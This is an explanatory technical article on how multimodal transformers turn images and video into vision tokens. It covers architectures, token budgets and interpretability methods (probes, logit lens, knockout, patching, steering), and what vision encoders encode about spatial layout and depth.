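# What vision tokens encode in multimodal transformers: space, time and the question of visual understanding

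## How images and video become tokens in a language model

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Such models describe photographs, read scanned documents, find buttons on a computer screen and answer questions about video clips. Researchers also call them vision-language models (VLMs), multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or, if they take video, VideoLLMs. Nearly all use a transformer, a type of neural network proposed in 2017 for machine translation and now used in the major chatbots.

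A transformer accepts only a sequence of vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. Text is already a sequence, but an image is a two-dimensional grid of pixels, and a video adds time. Multimodal models therefore have to convert visual input into a sequence of vectors, and most use three parts to process it. A vision encoder turns the pixels into a grid of feature vectors. A connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, which is the transformer, processes the converted vectors together with the text and writes the answer. The image vectors that enter the language model are called vision tokens, as are their later states inside it.

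### What a transformer does with a sequence

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table. From then on it works only with vectors, typically a few thousand numbers long. The sequence passes through a stack of layers, and each layer replaces every vector with an updated one of the same length. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

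Within a layer, a small network (the MLP) works on each vector by itself. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. From each vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the vector with three learned matrices. To update the token at position *p*, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence; a large product means a good match. The softmax function turns these products into positive weights that add up to one. The layer then sums the values with those weights and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the vector at *p*. Many such operations, or heads, run side by side in each layer. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, and with *d* for the length of a query, one head computes

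$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

*M* is the causal mask. Its entry for positions *p* and *q* is minus infinity if *q* is later than *p*, and zero otherwise. Softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Language models need this restriction because they learn by predicting the next token, which would be pointless if that token were already available.

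The image usually comes first in the sequence, followed by the question and then the answer. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) explains that the mask therefore lets information flow from the image to the question and from both to the answer, but never back. At every layer, the vision tokens for a photograph of a kitchen are the same whether the user goes on to ask about the colour of the kettle or about what stands to the left of it. The tokens must therefore encode any information about the layout of the room without access to the question. Some recent models, including those trained in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), loosen the mask so that the tokens of one image can attend to each other in both directions, but they still can't attend to the text that follows.

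### From pixels to a grid of vectors

All practical designs summarise regions of an image into tokens, because the simplest method, making every pixel a token, would take too much computation. An image of 336 by 336 pixels would give 112,896 tokens, and since attention compares tokens in pairs, each attention head would have to compute nearly 13 billion comparisons.

The older way to turn an image into vectors is to use a convolutional neural network, or CNN. A CNN slides small filters across the image, and each number a filter produces depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels. Later layers apply more filters to the results. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) explains that the area of the image that can influence a feature, called its receptive field, grows with each layer but stays centred on the same spot. CNNs also reduce the resolution of the grid. A standard ResNet,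 from the best-known family of CNNs, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each of which describes one region and some of its surroundings.

Early multimodal models used CNNs and treated this grid in different ways. Frozen, described in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick et al., 2021), discarded it. The system took the output of a ResNet after global pooling, which merges all grid positions into a single vector, and mapped that vector to two vectors the size of word embeddings. Two worked better than one or four. The seven-billion-parameter language model therefore received each image as two tokens, neither tied to a particular place in the image. On a standard set of questions about pictures, Frozen answered 29.5% correctly without any examples. A version trained on blacked-out images reached 26.2%, so language alone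 accounted for most of the score. Pooling is only one possible cause of this weak result, since Frozen had also learned from only about three million captioned images and had no practice in answering questions.

A year later, *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) also used a CNN as its encoder, but kept the two-dimensional grid of features from the last stage. It flattened this grid into a sequence, so each vector still represented a region of the image.

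By then the successor to the CNN already existed. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, had introduced the Vision Transformer, which replaces the sliding filters with the same machinery that language models use. It cuts an image of height *H* and width *W* into square patches with sides of *P* pixels, which gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. Take a patch of 14 by 14 pixels. With three colour values per pixel it holds 588 numbers, and a single learned matrix maps them to a vector, of length 1,024 in the "Large" version of the network. The model adds a position embedding, a learned vector that differs from place to place, because attention by itself takes no account of order. The sequence then runs through the layers, 24 of them in the Large version, without a causal mask: each patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer on. One vector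 per patch comes out at the end, in the same order as the patches went in.

Every layer of a CNN processes neighbouring pixels together and responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it occurs. A Vision Transformer has almost none of this structure built in. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that its position embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional arrangement of the patches before training, so the network has to learn all spatial relations from data. This is a handicap when there is little data. Large Vision Transformers did worse than ResNets when trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, but did better when trained on 303 million images, and then needed only a quarter to half as much computation for the same accuracy.

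This efficiency is the main reason for the switch from CNNs to Vision Transformers. CLIP, a system that learns from image-caption pairs by matching each image to its own caption, was another example. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compared several CNNs and several Vision Transformers as CLIP's image encoder and found the transformers about three times as efficient. The largest ResNet took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors, and the best Vision Transformer took 12 days on 256, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). Many later multimodal models used that transformer, ViT-L/14 (Large, with 14-pixel patches). *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the LLaVA series and Molmo among them, while Qwen2-VL has a bigger encoder of the same type.

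Vision Transformers may not be the best source of vision tokens. When Alayrac and colleagues replaced the CNN in a small Flamingo model with CLIP's ViT-L/14, the overall score fell by 5.8 points, although the two encoders had also been trained on different data. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) makes a more careful comparison. It tests several types of encoder in the same multimodal model, with the same pretraining and the same number of vision tokens. One is a state-space model, which builds up its features by scanning the grid in several directions. On tasks that require locating an object, the small state-space model scored 39.2 and the small Vision Transformer 17.8. On ordinary questions about images, the gap was only about five points. These encoders were trained only on ImageNet, so the results may not hold for encoders trained on billions of captions.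 Still, the field chose Vision Transformers largely for efficiency, and may have sacrificed some spatial information by doing so.

### Three ways to join vision to language

The most common design places the encoder's grid of feature vectors directly in the text sequence. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that researchers still study because its design is simple, does this with CLIP's ViT-L/14 as the encoder, a two-layer MLP as the connector and Vicuna as the language model, as described in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026). The connector processes each vector separately, so it changes their format but not their number or order. The vision tokens enter row by row, followed by the question. As a result, the last patch of one row is next to the first patch of the next row in the sequence, although they lie at opposite edges of the image,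 and patches that touch vertically are 24 positions apart. The language model has to recover the grid from position encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence, and from whatever traces of position the encoder left in the vectors. InternVL and the recent Qwen-VL models follow the same general plan, with more elaborate encoders and connectors.

Flamingo uses a second design, which keeps the visual vectors outside the text sequence. A module that Alayrac and colleagues call the Perceiver Resampler first condenses the features of each image or video, regardless of their number, into 64 vectors. The text contains only a marker where the image belongs. New cross-attention layers sit between the layers of an existing language model, whose weights stay fixed. In these new layers, the queries come from the text, and the keys and values come from the 64 visual vectors. Each new layer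 multiplies its output by tanh(*α*), where *α* is a learned number that starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original language model, and images affect its output only as training proceeds. Each text token attends directly only to the most recent image. Flamingo's cross-attention layers all use the same 64 vectors for an image, unlike the layers of LLaVA's language model, which each update the vision tokens.

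The third design has no separate pretrained encoder. Fuyu, from the company Adept, passes each patch through one linear projection and straight into the language model. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) reports that Fuyu performed significantly worse than models of similar size from the same period. Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, instead uses a separately trained tokenizer to convert the image into discrete codes from a fixed vocabulary, so the transformer can process and generate images in the same way as words.

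Encoder-free models remained experimental for some time but reached production in 2026. Most models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang et al., 2026) have a vision encoder, but the one with 12 billion parameters takes raw image patches. According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, this design avoids the delay and memory use of a separate encoder. The Chinese company Moonshot kept an encoder in its open model Kimi K3 but trained the encoder from scratch together with the language model. Most current multimodal models still build on a pretrained encoder, according to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni et al., 2026).

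Researchers disagree on whether that will last. Chen and colleagues trained two series of models, one with a pretrained encoder and one without, and compared their loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct next tokens. The encoder-free models had higher loss at every size, but they improved faster with more computation. If these trends continue, the two series should draw level at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train a recent flagship model. For text that depends on fine perception, such as captions and the content of documents, they are forecast to draw level much later.

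Brown and colleagues trained well past that budget, to 2.9 × 10²² operations, and their encoder-free models still trailed on questions about images. Giving the language model as many extra parameters as an encoder has did not close the gap. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because one team measured loss and the other measured answers to questions, and they count computation differently. Answers seem the better guide to what a model gets out of an image, since Brown and colleagues show that a loss averaged over text and images can hide a visual deficit. They also found that pretraining the encoder separately helped little. An encoder that started from random weights did as well, and so did extra vision-only parameters inside the first layers of the language model. If they are right, having some part of the network work on vision alone matters much more than where that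 part sits or whether it was trained beforehand.

An encoder-free model seems to develop something like an encoder internally. Chen and colleagues observed that the early layers of the language model transform vision tokens heavily but treat text tokens much as a model with an encoder would. Letting image patches attend to one another in both directions also helped more as training grew. In a model with an encoder, the patches have already done this in the Vision Transformer, before the language model applies its causal mask.

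### How many tokens an image or a video costs

LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which form a 24 by 24 grid. The connector produces one vision token per patch, so the language model receives 576 vision tokens. A typical question adds perhaps 20 text tokens.

To capture more detail in large images, InternVL-3.5 cuts them into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and adds a small version of the whole image as an overview. It splits each tile into 32 by 32 patches and merges every two-by-two block into one token, which leaves a 16 by 16 grid of 256 tokens. The overview also takes 256 tokens, so an image cut into six tiles takes 1,792.

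Video multiplies all this by the number of frames. Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, write the number of patches for *T* frames as

$$N_v = T \times \frac{H}{p} \times \frac{W}{p}$$

with *p* for the side of a patch. The model lines up the resulting tokens frame after frame and puts the text behind them. Eight frames at LLaVA-1.5's resolution make 4,608 tokens. That is eight times as many as for one image, but attention works on pairs, so the number of comparisons among vision tokens rises 64-fold. A one-minute clip at one frame per second would need 34,560 tokens, and an hour about two million. Developers respond by using few frames and by compressing each one. Kim and colleagues gave their main model eight frames with 144 tokens each, a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's number.

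| Input | Tokens per image, tile or frame | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One image, LLaVA-1.5 | 24 × 24 = 576 | 576 |
| Six tiles and an overview, InternVL-3.5 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 1,792 |
| Eight frames at LLaVA-1.5's resolution | 576 | 4,608 |
| Eight frames, main model of Kim and colleagues | 144 | 1,152 |

If a model samples eight frames evenly from a ten-second clip, the frames are more than a second apart, and the encoder receives nothing that happens entirely between two of them. The encoder often adds no information about time either. Flamingo's encoder, for instance, processes each frame independently, and the model then adds a learned embedding for the frame's position in time. In a model that uses a causal mask throughout, a frame's tokens can draw on earlier frames but not later ones.

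### What and where come apart

In tests by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, the order of the vision tokens mattered much more for locating objects than for naming them. They shuffled all of an image's vision tokens before the language model processed them, which kept every vector but changed the order. They then had the models list the objects in the image and, separately, give the coordinates of a box around one of them. With shuffled tokens, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 named the target object in 62% of cases, slightly more than the 58% it managed with the tokens in order, but its score for the boxes fell from 35 to 2. InternVL-3.5, a much stronger model, fell from 83% to 81% on naming and from 73 to 5 on boxes.

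Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, applied the shuffle at an earlier stage, to the pixels. They cut each image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, shuffled them, and measured how much worse a model then predicted the accompanying text. This increase in loss measures how much the model had gained from the arrangement of the image, as opposed to its colours, textures and fragments of shape. They tested a small language model with and without a pretrained encoder. The two versions did about equally well on shuffled images for five of six kinds of image, but the version with the encoder did better on intact images, so the encoder's advantage came almost entirely from the arrangement.

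For scanned documents that advantage was large. With the encoder, the arrangement improved prediction by 0.70 nats per text token, roughly doubling the probability of the correct token on average. Without the encoder, the improvement was 0.06 nats, or about a 6% increase in that probability. These were small models early in their training. A copy of the encoder with random weights helped no more than the bare projection did. This seems to conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that pretraining is optional, but the copy had been trained on only 8 billion tokens, and their shortest runs were several times as long. Gemma 4 12B and other public encoder-free models do extract the arrangement, gaining 0.53 to 0.76 nats from it on the same documents, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders.

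A model can receive every piece of an image and name what is in it even when the information about position is missing or scrambled. The same could be true of time, since a few frames in any order may be enough to recognise a person cooking in a kitchen. Whether the vision tokens preserve facts about position and time, and whether the model uses those facts when it answers, are separate questions that need separate evidence. Improving the language model cannot recover a fact that never reached the tokens. If the fact did reach them and the answer is still wrong, the fault lies in a later stage of processing.

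## How researchers test what a representation encodes

A multimodal model might be given an image of a red square to the left of a blue one and asked, "Is the red square on the left or on the right?" If it answers "left" without guessing, some of its activations, the vectors that represent tokens at each layer, must carry information about how the squares are arranged. Researchers make three claims about these activations.

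Information is *present* if some function, however complicated, could recover it from the activations. This is a weak condition, since the raw pixels already meet it. Information is *readable* if a simple function, usually a linear one, can recover it. A network's layers cannot add information about the image, but they can make it more readable by rearranging it into forms that later steps can easily use. Information is *used* if the model's answer depends on it.

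| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier on activations | The information is present and readable |
| Logit lens | Applies the model's output layer to an earlier activation | The information is readable as words |
| Attention knockout | Blocks attention between chosen tokens | The model uses that route |
| Activation patching | Replaces an activation with one from another input | The model uses what differs between the two |
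| Steering | Adds a direction to an activation | The direction can change the answer |

### Linear probes and their controls

To build a probe for the two squares, a researcher generates many images, half with red on the left and half with red on the right, and saves one activation per image from a chosen layer. The model itself stays fixed. The probe computes

$$y = Wh + b$$

where *h* is the activation, *W* is a learned matrix with one row per label, and *b* is a learned offset for each label. The label with the highest score in *y* is the prediction. With two labels a single row is enough: the probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* and predicts "left" if the result is positive. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far *h* lies along it.

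Suppose this probe is right 90% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50% with two labels but only 20% with five. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, correct for this with

$$a' = \frac{a_o - a_c}{1 - a_c}$$

where *a*ₒ is the observed accuracy and *a*_c the chance accuracy; results below chance count as zero. An accuracy of 90% becomes 0.8 with two labels and 0.875 with five. A network with random weights provides a stricter baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information even from such networks.

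The test images must also differ from the training images in more than the position of the squares. If every picture has the same background, or if the red square is slightly larger whenever it is on the left, the probe can use that. Theodoridis and colleagues rendered traffic scenes that were identical except for one property, such as the side of the road on which a pedestrian walks. They trained their probes on scenes from some simulated towns and tested them on scenes from another.

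Even then, the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. To measure this, they had probes name the part of speech of each word in a text, and then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task. For the control they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The language model could not have encoded these tags, so the probe had to memorise them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

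$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary.

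Control tasks need some redesign for images. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them. Even for words, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control may be too easy, because it gives each word one fixed tag, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning instead of to words. For the squares, a researcher could give a random label to each pair of positions they can occupy. A probe that learned those labels well could also have memorised the real ones layout by layout, without finding any general direction for "left".

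Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, partly because they want to support different claims. The most powerful probe gives the best estimate of what information the activations contain, while a linear probe tests what can be read from them linearly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A property takes more bits if extracting it requires a complicated probe or many examples.

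### Why a failed probe does not show absence

Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is +1 if the left square is red and −1 if it is blue, and the second encodes the right square's colour in the same way. The product of the numbers is +1 if the squares have the same colour and −1 if they don't. But no weighted sum of the numbers separates the two same-colour cases from the two mixed ones, so a linear probe can't reliably tell whether the colours match, even though the activation contains that information.

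A probe can also fail because of how the researcher prepared the activations. An image yields hundreds of vision tokens but the probe needs one vector, so Theodoridis and colleagues first averaged all the tokens, which discards their order. If each token encoded only the colour of its own patch, the picture of the two squares and its mirror image would have the same average, even though the order of the tokens reveals the arrangement. The team therefore also averaged the left and right halves of the image separately and joined the two averages. Some spatial properties that had seemed missing from the vision encoder then became readable.

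A linear probe's failure means more at the very end of the model, where only a linear map from the final token's activation to word scores remains. The choice between "left" and "right" depends on the difference between two of those scores, so if no linear probe can distinguish the two images at that point, the model can't either.

Researchers train a probe separately from the model, so the probe's accuracy does not show whether any later layer uses the same direction in the activations. Belinkov describes experiments in which erasing a detectable property from a language model's activations did not always make the model's predictions much worse.

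### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. A researcher takes an activation *h* from an intermediate layer and applies the model's own output layer to it:

$$\text{logits} = U \, \text{norm}(h)$$

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and *U* is the output matrix, with one row per token in the vocabulary. The resulting logits are the scores that softmax would turn into probabilities. The row for "red" works as a ready-made linear probe for that word. If "red" ranks near the top for a vision token that covers the red square, the colour is readable in the format the model uses for its output.

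The logit lens can't memorise labels as a trained probe can, but a negative result is even harder to interpret than one from a probe. An intermediate layer may encode red along a different direction from the one that the output layer reads, and a vision token need not represent its position in the image as the word "left".

### Attention knockout

To find out whether the model uses some information, researchers have to interfere with its computation. In attention knockout, they set additional entries of the causal mask *M* to minus infinity, for instance those that let the final token attend to the vision tokens of the red square at layers 10 to 13. If the model no longer answers "left", its original answer depended on the blocked attention.

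Knockout doesn't show what information the blocked connection carried. If the answer doesn't change, the red square's tokens may still be the source, because the information could have moved at an earlier layer or through the question's tokens. To limit these other routes, Schaumlöffel and colleagues cut an object's tokens off from all the text after the image, four layers at a time. Blocking single layers had weaker effects.

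Attention weights without intervention are only correlational evidence. A token of the red square may receive a large weight but contain no information about its position, and later layers may ignore what the token adds. Theodoridis and colleagues cite two studies in which models often attended to the right part of an image but still gave the wrong answer.

### Activation patching

Activation patching changes a model's internal state, whereas the logit lens reads it (*PatchLens*, 2026). The method uses three runs of the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023) call them clean, corrupted and patched in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In the clean run, the model receives the original image and a question and answers "left", and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it receives the mirror image with the same question and answers "right". The patched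 run repeats the corrupted run, but the researcher replaces some activations, such as those of all vision tokens at layer 8, with the ones saved from the clean run.

Let *D* be the logit of "left" minus the logit of "right". The effect of the patch is the share of the gap between the first two runs that it closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

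Suppose *D* is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The patch raises *D* by 3.5, out of a gap of 5 between the corrupted and clean runs, so the effect is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the original preference scores 1.

The measure can be misleading. If a patch damages the computation and makes the two answers equally likely, *D* is 0 but the effect is still 2 / 5 = 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately. They still prefer logits to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The ratio also becomes useless when the two runs hardly differ. When Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal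 Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, asked about position but changed the image's colours instead of mirroring it, their version of the ratio ranged from about −20 to 20.

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the original answer. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can disagree. If the model needs intact tokens from both squares, restoring only the red square's tokens doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting only those tokens breaks it. If the background tokens also carry the arrangement and either source is enough, restoring one source recovers the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't change it. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a case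 much like the second. Swapping the tokens of coloured squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the surrounding background tokens as well did.

Activation patching can only trace what differs between two inputs, and Cui and colleagues use this to test what an activation carries. In a version with two squares instead of their three, the first run shows a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and asks for the colour on the left. The second run shows a green square on the left and a black one on the right, and asks for the colour on the right. The researcher copies the final token's activation from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", the activation carried the position being asked about, and if it changes to "black", the activation carried the colour itself.

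### Steering

A patch replaces everything in an activation at once. Steering changes it along one direction only:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A researcher can take the direction *v* from the weights of a probe, or compute it as the average activation with the red square on the left minus the average with it on the right. The researcher then adds *αv* to the activations while the model processes the mirror image, where the number *α* sets the strength of the change. If the answer changes from "right" to "left", the direction can influence the answer.

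A large enough vector might change a model's answer whatever its direction, because longer vectors disturb the model more. Researchers therefore need to compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same length. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues scaled their directions to five times the length of the activation they modified. When they tried to reverse 11 models' answers to questions about left and right, the median success rate was about 64% for position vectors and 29.5% for noise vectors of equal length. Without the noise vectors for comparison, nearly half of the position vectors' success would have looked like evidence about position.

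### Unnatural states and selected samples

Patching and steering can produce activations that no real image would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius *r* centred at (0, 0), and two of them are (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*). A patch that combines the first coordinate of the first with the second coordinate of the second gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but the patched activation may trigger a pathway that natural inputs never use and that happens to produce the expected answer.

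Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four text-only language models. The distance between a patched activation and the nearest natural one did not distinguish successes that came from a planted pathway from other successes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one task for a method that searches for a direction that changes the answer. The direction it finds may not be the most natural one. The test can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its range. Even so, the results suggest treating directions optimised to change the answer more cautiously than activations copied whole from another natural input.

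The choice of corrupted input matters for the same reason. Zhang and Nanda compared random noise with natural replacements, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower", in a test of factual recall. The peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with replacements, and in another task noise disrupted the model's normal attention patterns. For the squares, a mirror image is therefore safer than a picture covered in noise.

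Most patching studies also begin with questions that the model answers correctly, since there has to be a working behaviour to trace. Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept only the 2,248 of 6,403 objects that all three of their models named in the original image and no longer named after an editing program had removed them. Cui and colleagues also patched only correctly answered examples, although one of their models, Pixtral-12B, answered just 55% of the questions about coloured squares correctly. In the other 45%, the same mechanism may be missing, or it may work but be overridden by something else. To check whether their account extended to errors, Cui and colleagues steered two other models on photographs that those models had got wrong. In Qwen2-VL-2B, steering with directions for position corrected 54.5% of the errors, compared with 13.1% for random directions.

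## What vision encoders keep of spatial layout and depth

A vision encoder outputs its vectors in grid order, so the order alone indicates which part of the image each vector describes. The vectors themselves can also encode spatial information, such as their own position, the distance from the camera to the surface shown in the patch, or which neighbouring patches belong to the same object. How much of this they encode varies widely between encoders because of differences in both architecture and training.

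### Where position comes from

A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so in theory a pattern should produce the same features in the top left corner of an image as in the middle. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested this on VGG16 and ResNet-152, two CNNs trained to classify photographs. They froze each network and trained a small readout on its features to produce a map whose values rise from the left edge of the image to the right. The map was the same for every image, so image content could not help predict it. The readout was a single convolution, which treats all locations alike, so it could produce the map only if the features differed from place to place.

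The readout failed on raw pixels, with a correlation of 0.012 between its output and the target. The correlation was 0.742 on VGG's features and 0.933 on ResNet's. An entirely black image gave 0.987 with ResNet.

The position information comes largely from padding. To stop the grid from shrinking, CNNs surround it with zeros before each convolution. Filters at the border respond to this artificial edge, and every further layer spreads traces of it inward. This fits the rise in correlation with depth, from 0.101 for VGG's first block of layers to 0.657 for its fifth. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG, the correlation for all blocks together fell from 0.742 to 0.381. Part of that drop could be damage to a network whose weights had adapted to padding. But in the reverse experiment, padding the readout with two rings of zeros raised its score on raw pixels from 0.012 to 0.397.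 In a larger follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) concluded that CNNs without padding do not encode position.

*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that some positional information survives global pooling because different channels (entries of the feature vector) encode different positions. Frozen's two image tokens came from a pooled ResNet vector, so they may have contained some information about where things were, although neither token corresponded to a particular region of the image.

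A Vision Transformer relies on an explicit position encoding instead. CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder from Meta that learned from images without captions, use learned position embeddings, which make position part of each vector's content from the start. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the patch's coordinate. If *R*ₘ is the rotation for coordinate *m*, the match between a query *q* at *m* and a key *k* at *n* is

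$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

Rotary position embedding rotates pairs of numbers in each patch's query and key vectors, some according to the patch's horizontal coordinate and others according to its vertical one. The match between a query and a key then depends on the offset between the two patches, not on where they lie in the image. Since the rotation affects only attention, a patch vector starts with no information about its position and can gain it only through attention to other patches.

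The choice affects which image sizes a model can process directly. InternVL-3.5 has learned embeddings for a fixed grid, so it must cut large images into tiles, as Theodoridis and colleagues point out, while models with RoPE can process images of many sizes directly. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) also randomly stretched or shrank the coordinates during training, by a factor between 0.5 and 2, to make the encoder more robust to changes in resolution and shape.

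Attention mixes information between patches in every layer, so a vector at the end of the encoder may no longer mainly describe its own patch. Whether it still does depends a good deal on training.

### What each loss rewards

CLIP turns each image into one vector *u* and each caption into one vector *t*. For a batch of *N* pairs, the image half of its loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i \cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

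where *τ* is a learned number that scales the scores. The loss falls when an image matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch. If the caption is "a dog on a beach", encoding a dog and a beach is usually enough. The dog's position would help only if the captions mentioned it and another caption in the batch differed in little else. In CLIP's Vision Transformer, *u* comes from the class token, an extra vector that stands for no patch, so the patch vectors matter only for what they pass on to it.

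SigLIP replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no classification for each pair of image and caption, but it still compares a single vector for the image with a single vector for the caption. Its successor adds training tasks that depend on regions of the image. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports significant improvements in localisation and in dense prediction, meaning tasks that need an output for every part of the image. But *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the losses for masked patches and other dense features were added only in the last 20% of training.

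DINOv2 and DINOv3 are trained without captions. Their training uses two copies of the encoder, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. One loss trains the student to match the teacher's summary of an image when the two receive different crops of it. A second loss trains the student to predict the teacher's vectors for patches that are hidden from the student. This loss is computed separately at each hidden position, so a patch vector has to encode what is at its location and how that fits the surroundings.

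These two losses can pull in different directions. In a DINOv3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, Siméoni and colleagues saw image classification improve throughout training, while segmentation, the labelling of individual pixels, began to decline after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. Over the same period the patch vectors grew more similar to the class token. The team's remedy, Gram anchoring, adds the loss

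$$\left\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2$$

*X*_S contains the student's patch vectors, scaled to length one, and *X*_G contains those from an earlier checkpoint. Each matrix product gives the similarity between every pair of patches. The vectors can change as long as these similarities stay the same. The team added the loss after a million steps, and performance on segmentation and other dense tasks improved within the next 10,000.

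Stable similarities within one image don't guarantee that features match between two images of the same scene. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant of Gram anchoring and found that its effects differed with model size. In a base-size Vision Transformer, the variant substantially improved matching between views but had mixed effects on how well a probe could read local appearance. In a large one, it made local appearance easier to read in the deep layers but didn't consistently improve matching.

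### Depth and surface orientation

*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024), known as Probe3D, compared encoders on two properties of visible surfaces, their distance from the camera and the direction they face (the surface normal). The probe is a small convolutional network that takes frozen features from several layers and predicts a value for every pixel. The team chose a nonlinear probe because they saw no reason why a network should encode geometry linearly. For depth, the probe assigns probabilities to 256 distances and takes their weighted average.

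The results below are for indoor photographs. A depth prediction counts as correct if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, and a surface normal prediction counts as correct if it is within 11.25 degrees of the true normal.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Depth correct (%) | Normals correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 93.4 | 62.0 |
| DeiT III | Class labels | 86.9 | 39.6 |
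| Stable Diffusion | Generating images from text | 82.6 | 58.3 |
| MiDaS (larger) | Depth maps | 78.7 | 49.6 |
| CLIP with a ConvNeXt | Captions | 78.1 | 43.5 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 63.8 | 30.7 |
| CLIP with a Vision Transformer | Captions | 52.5 | 30.1 |

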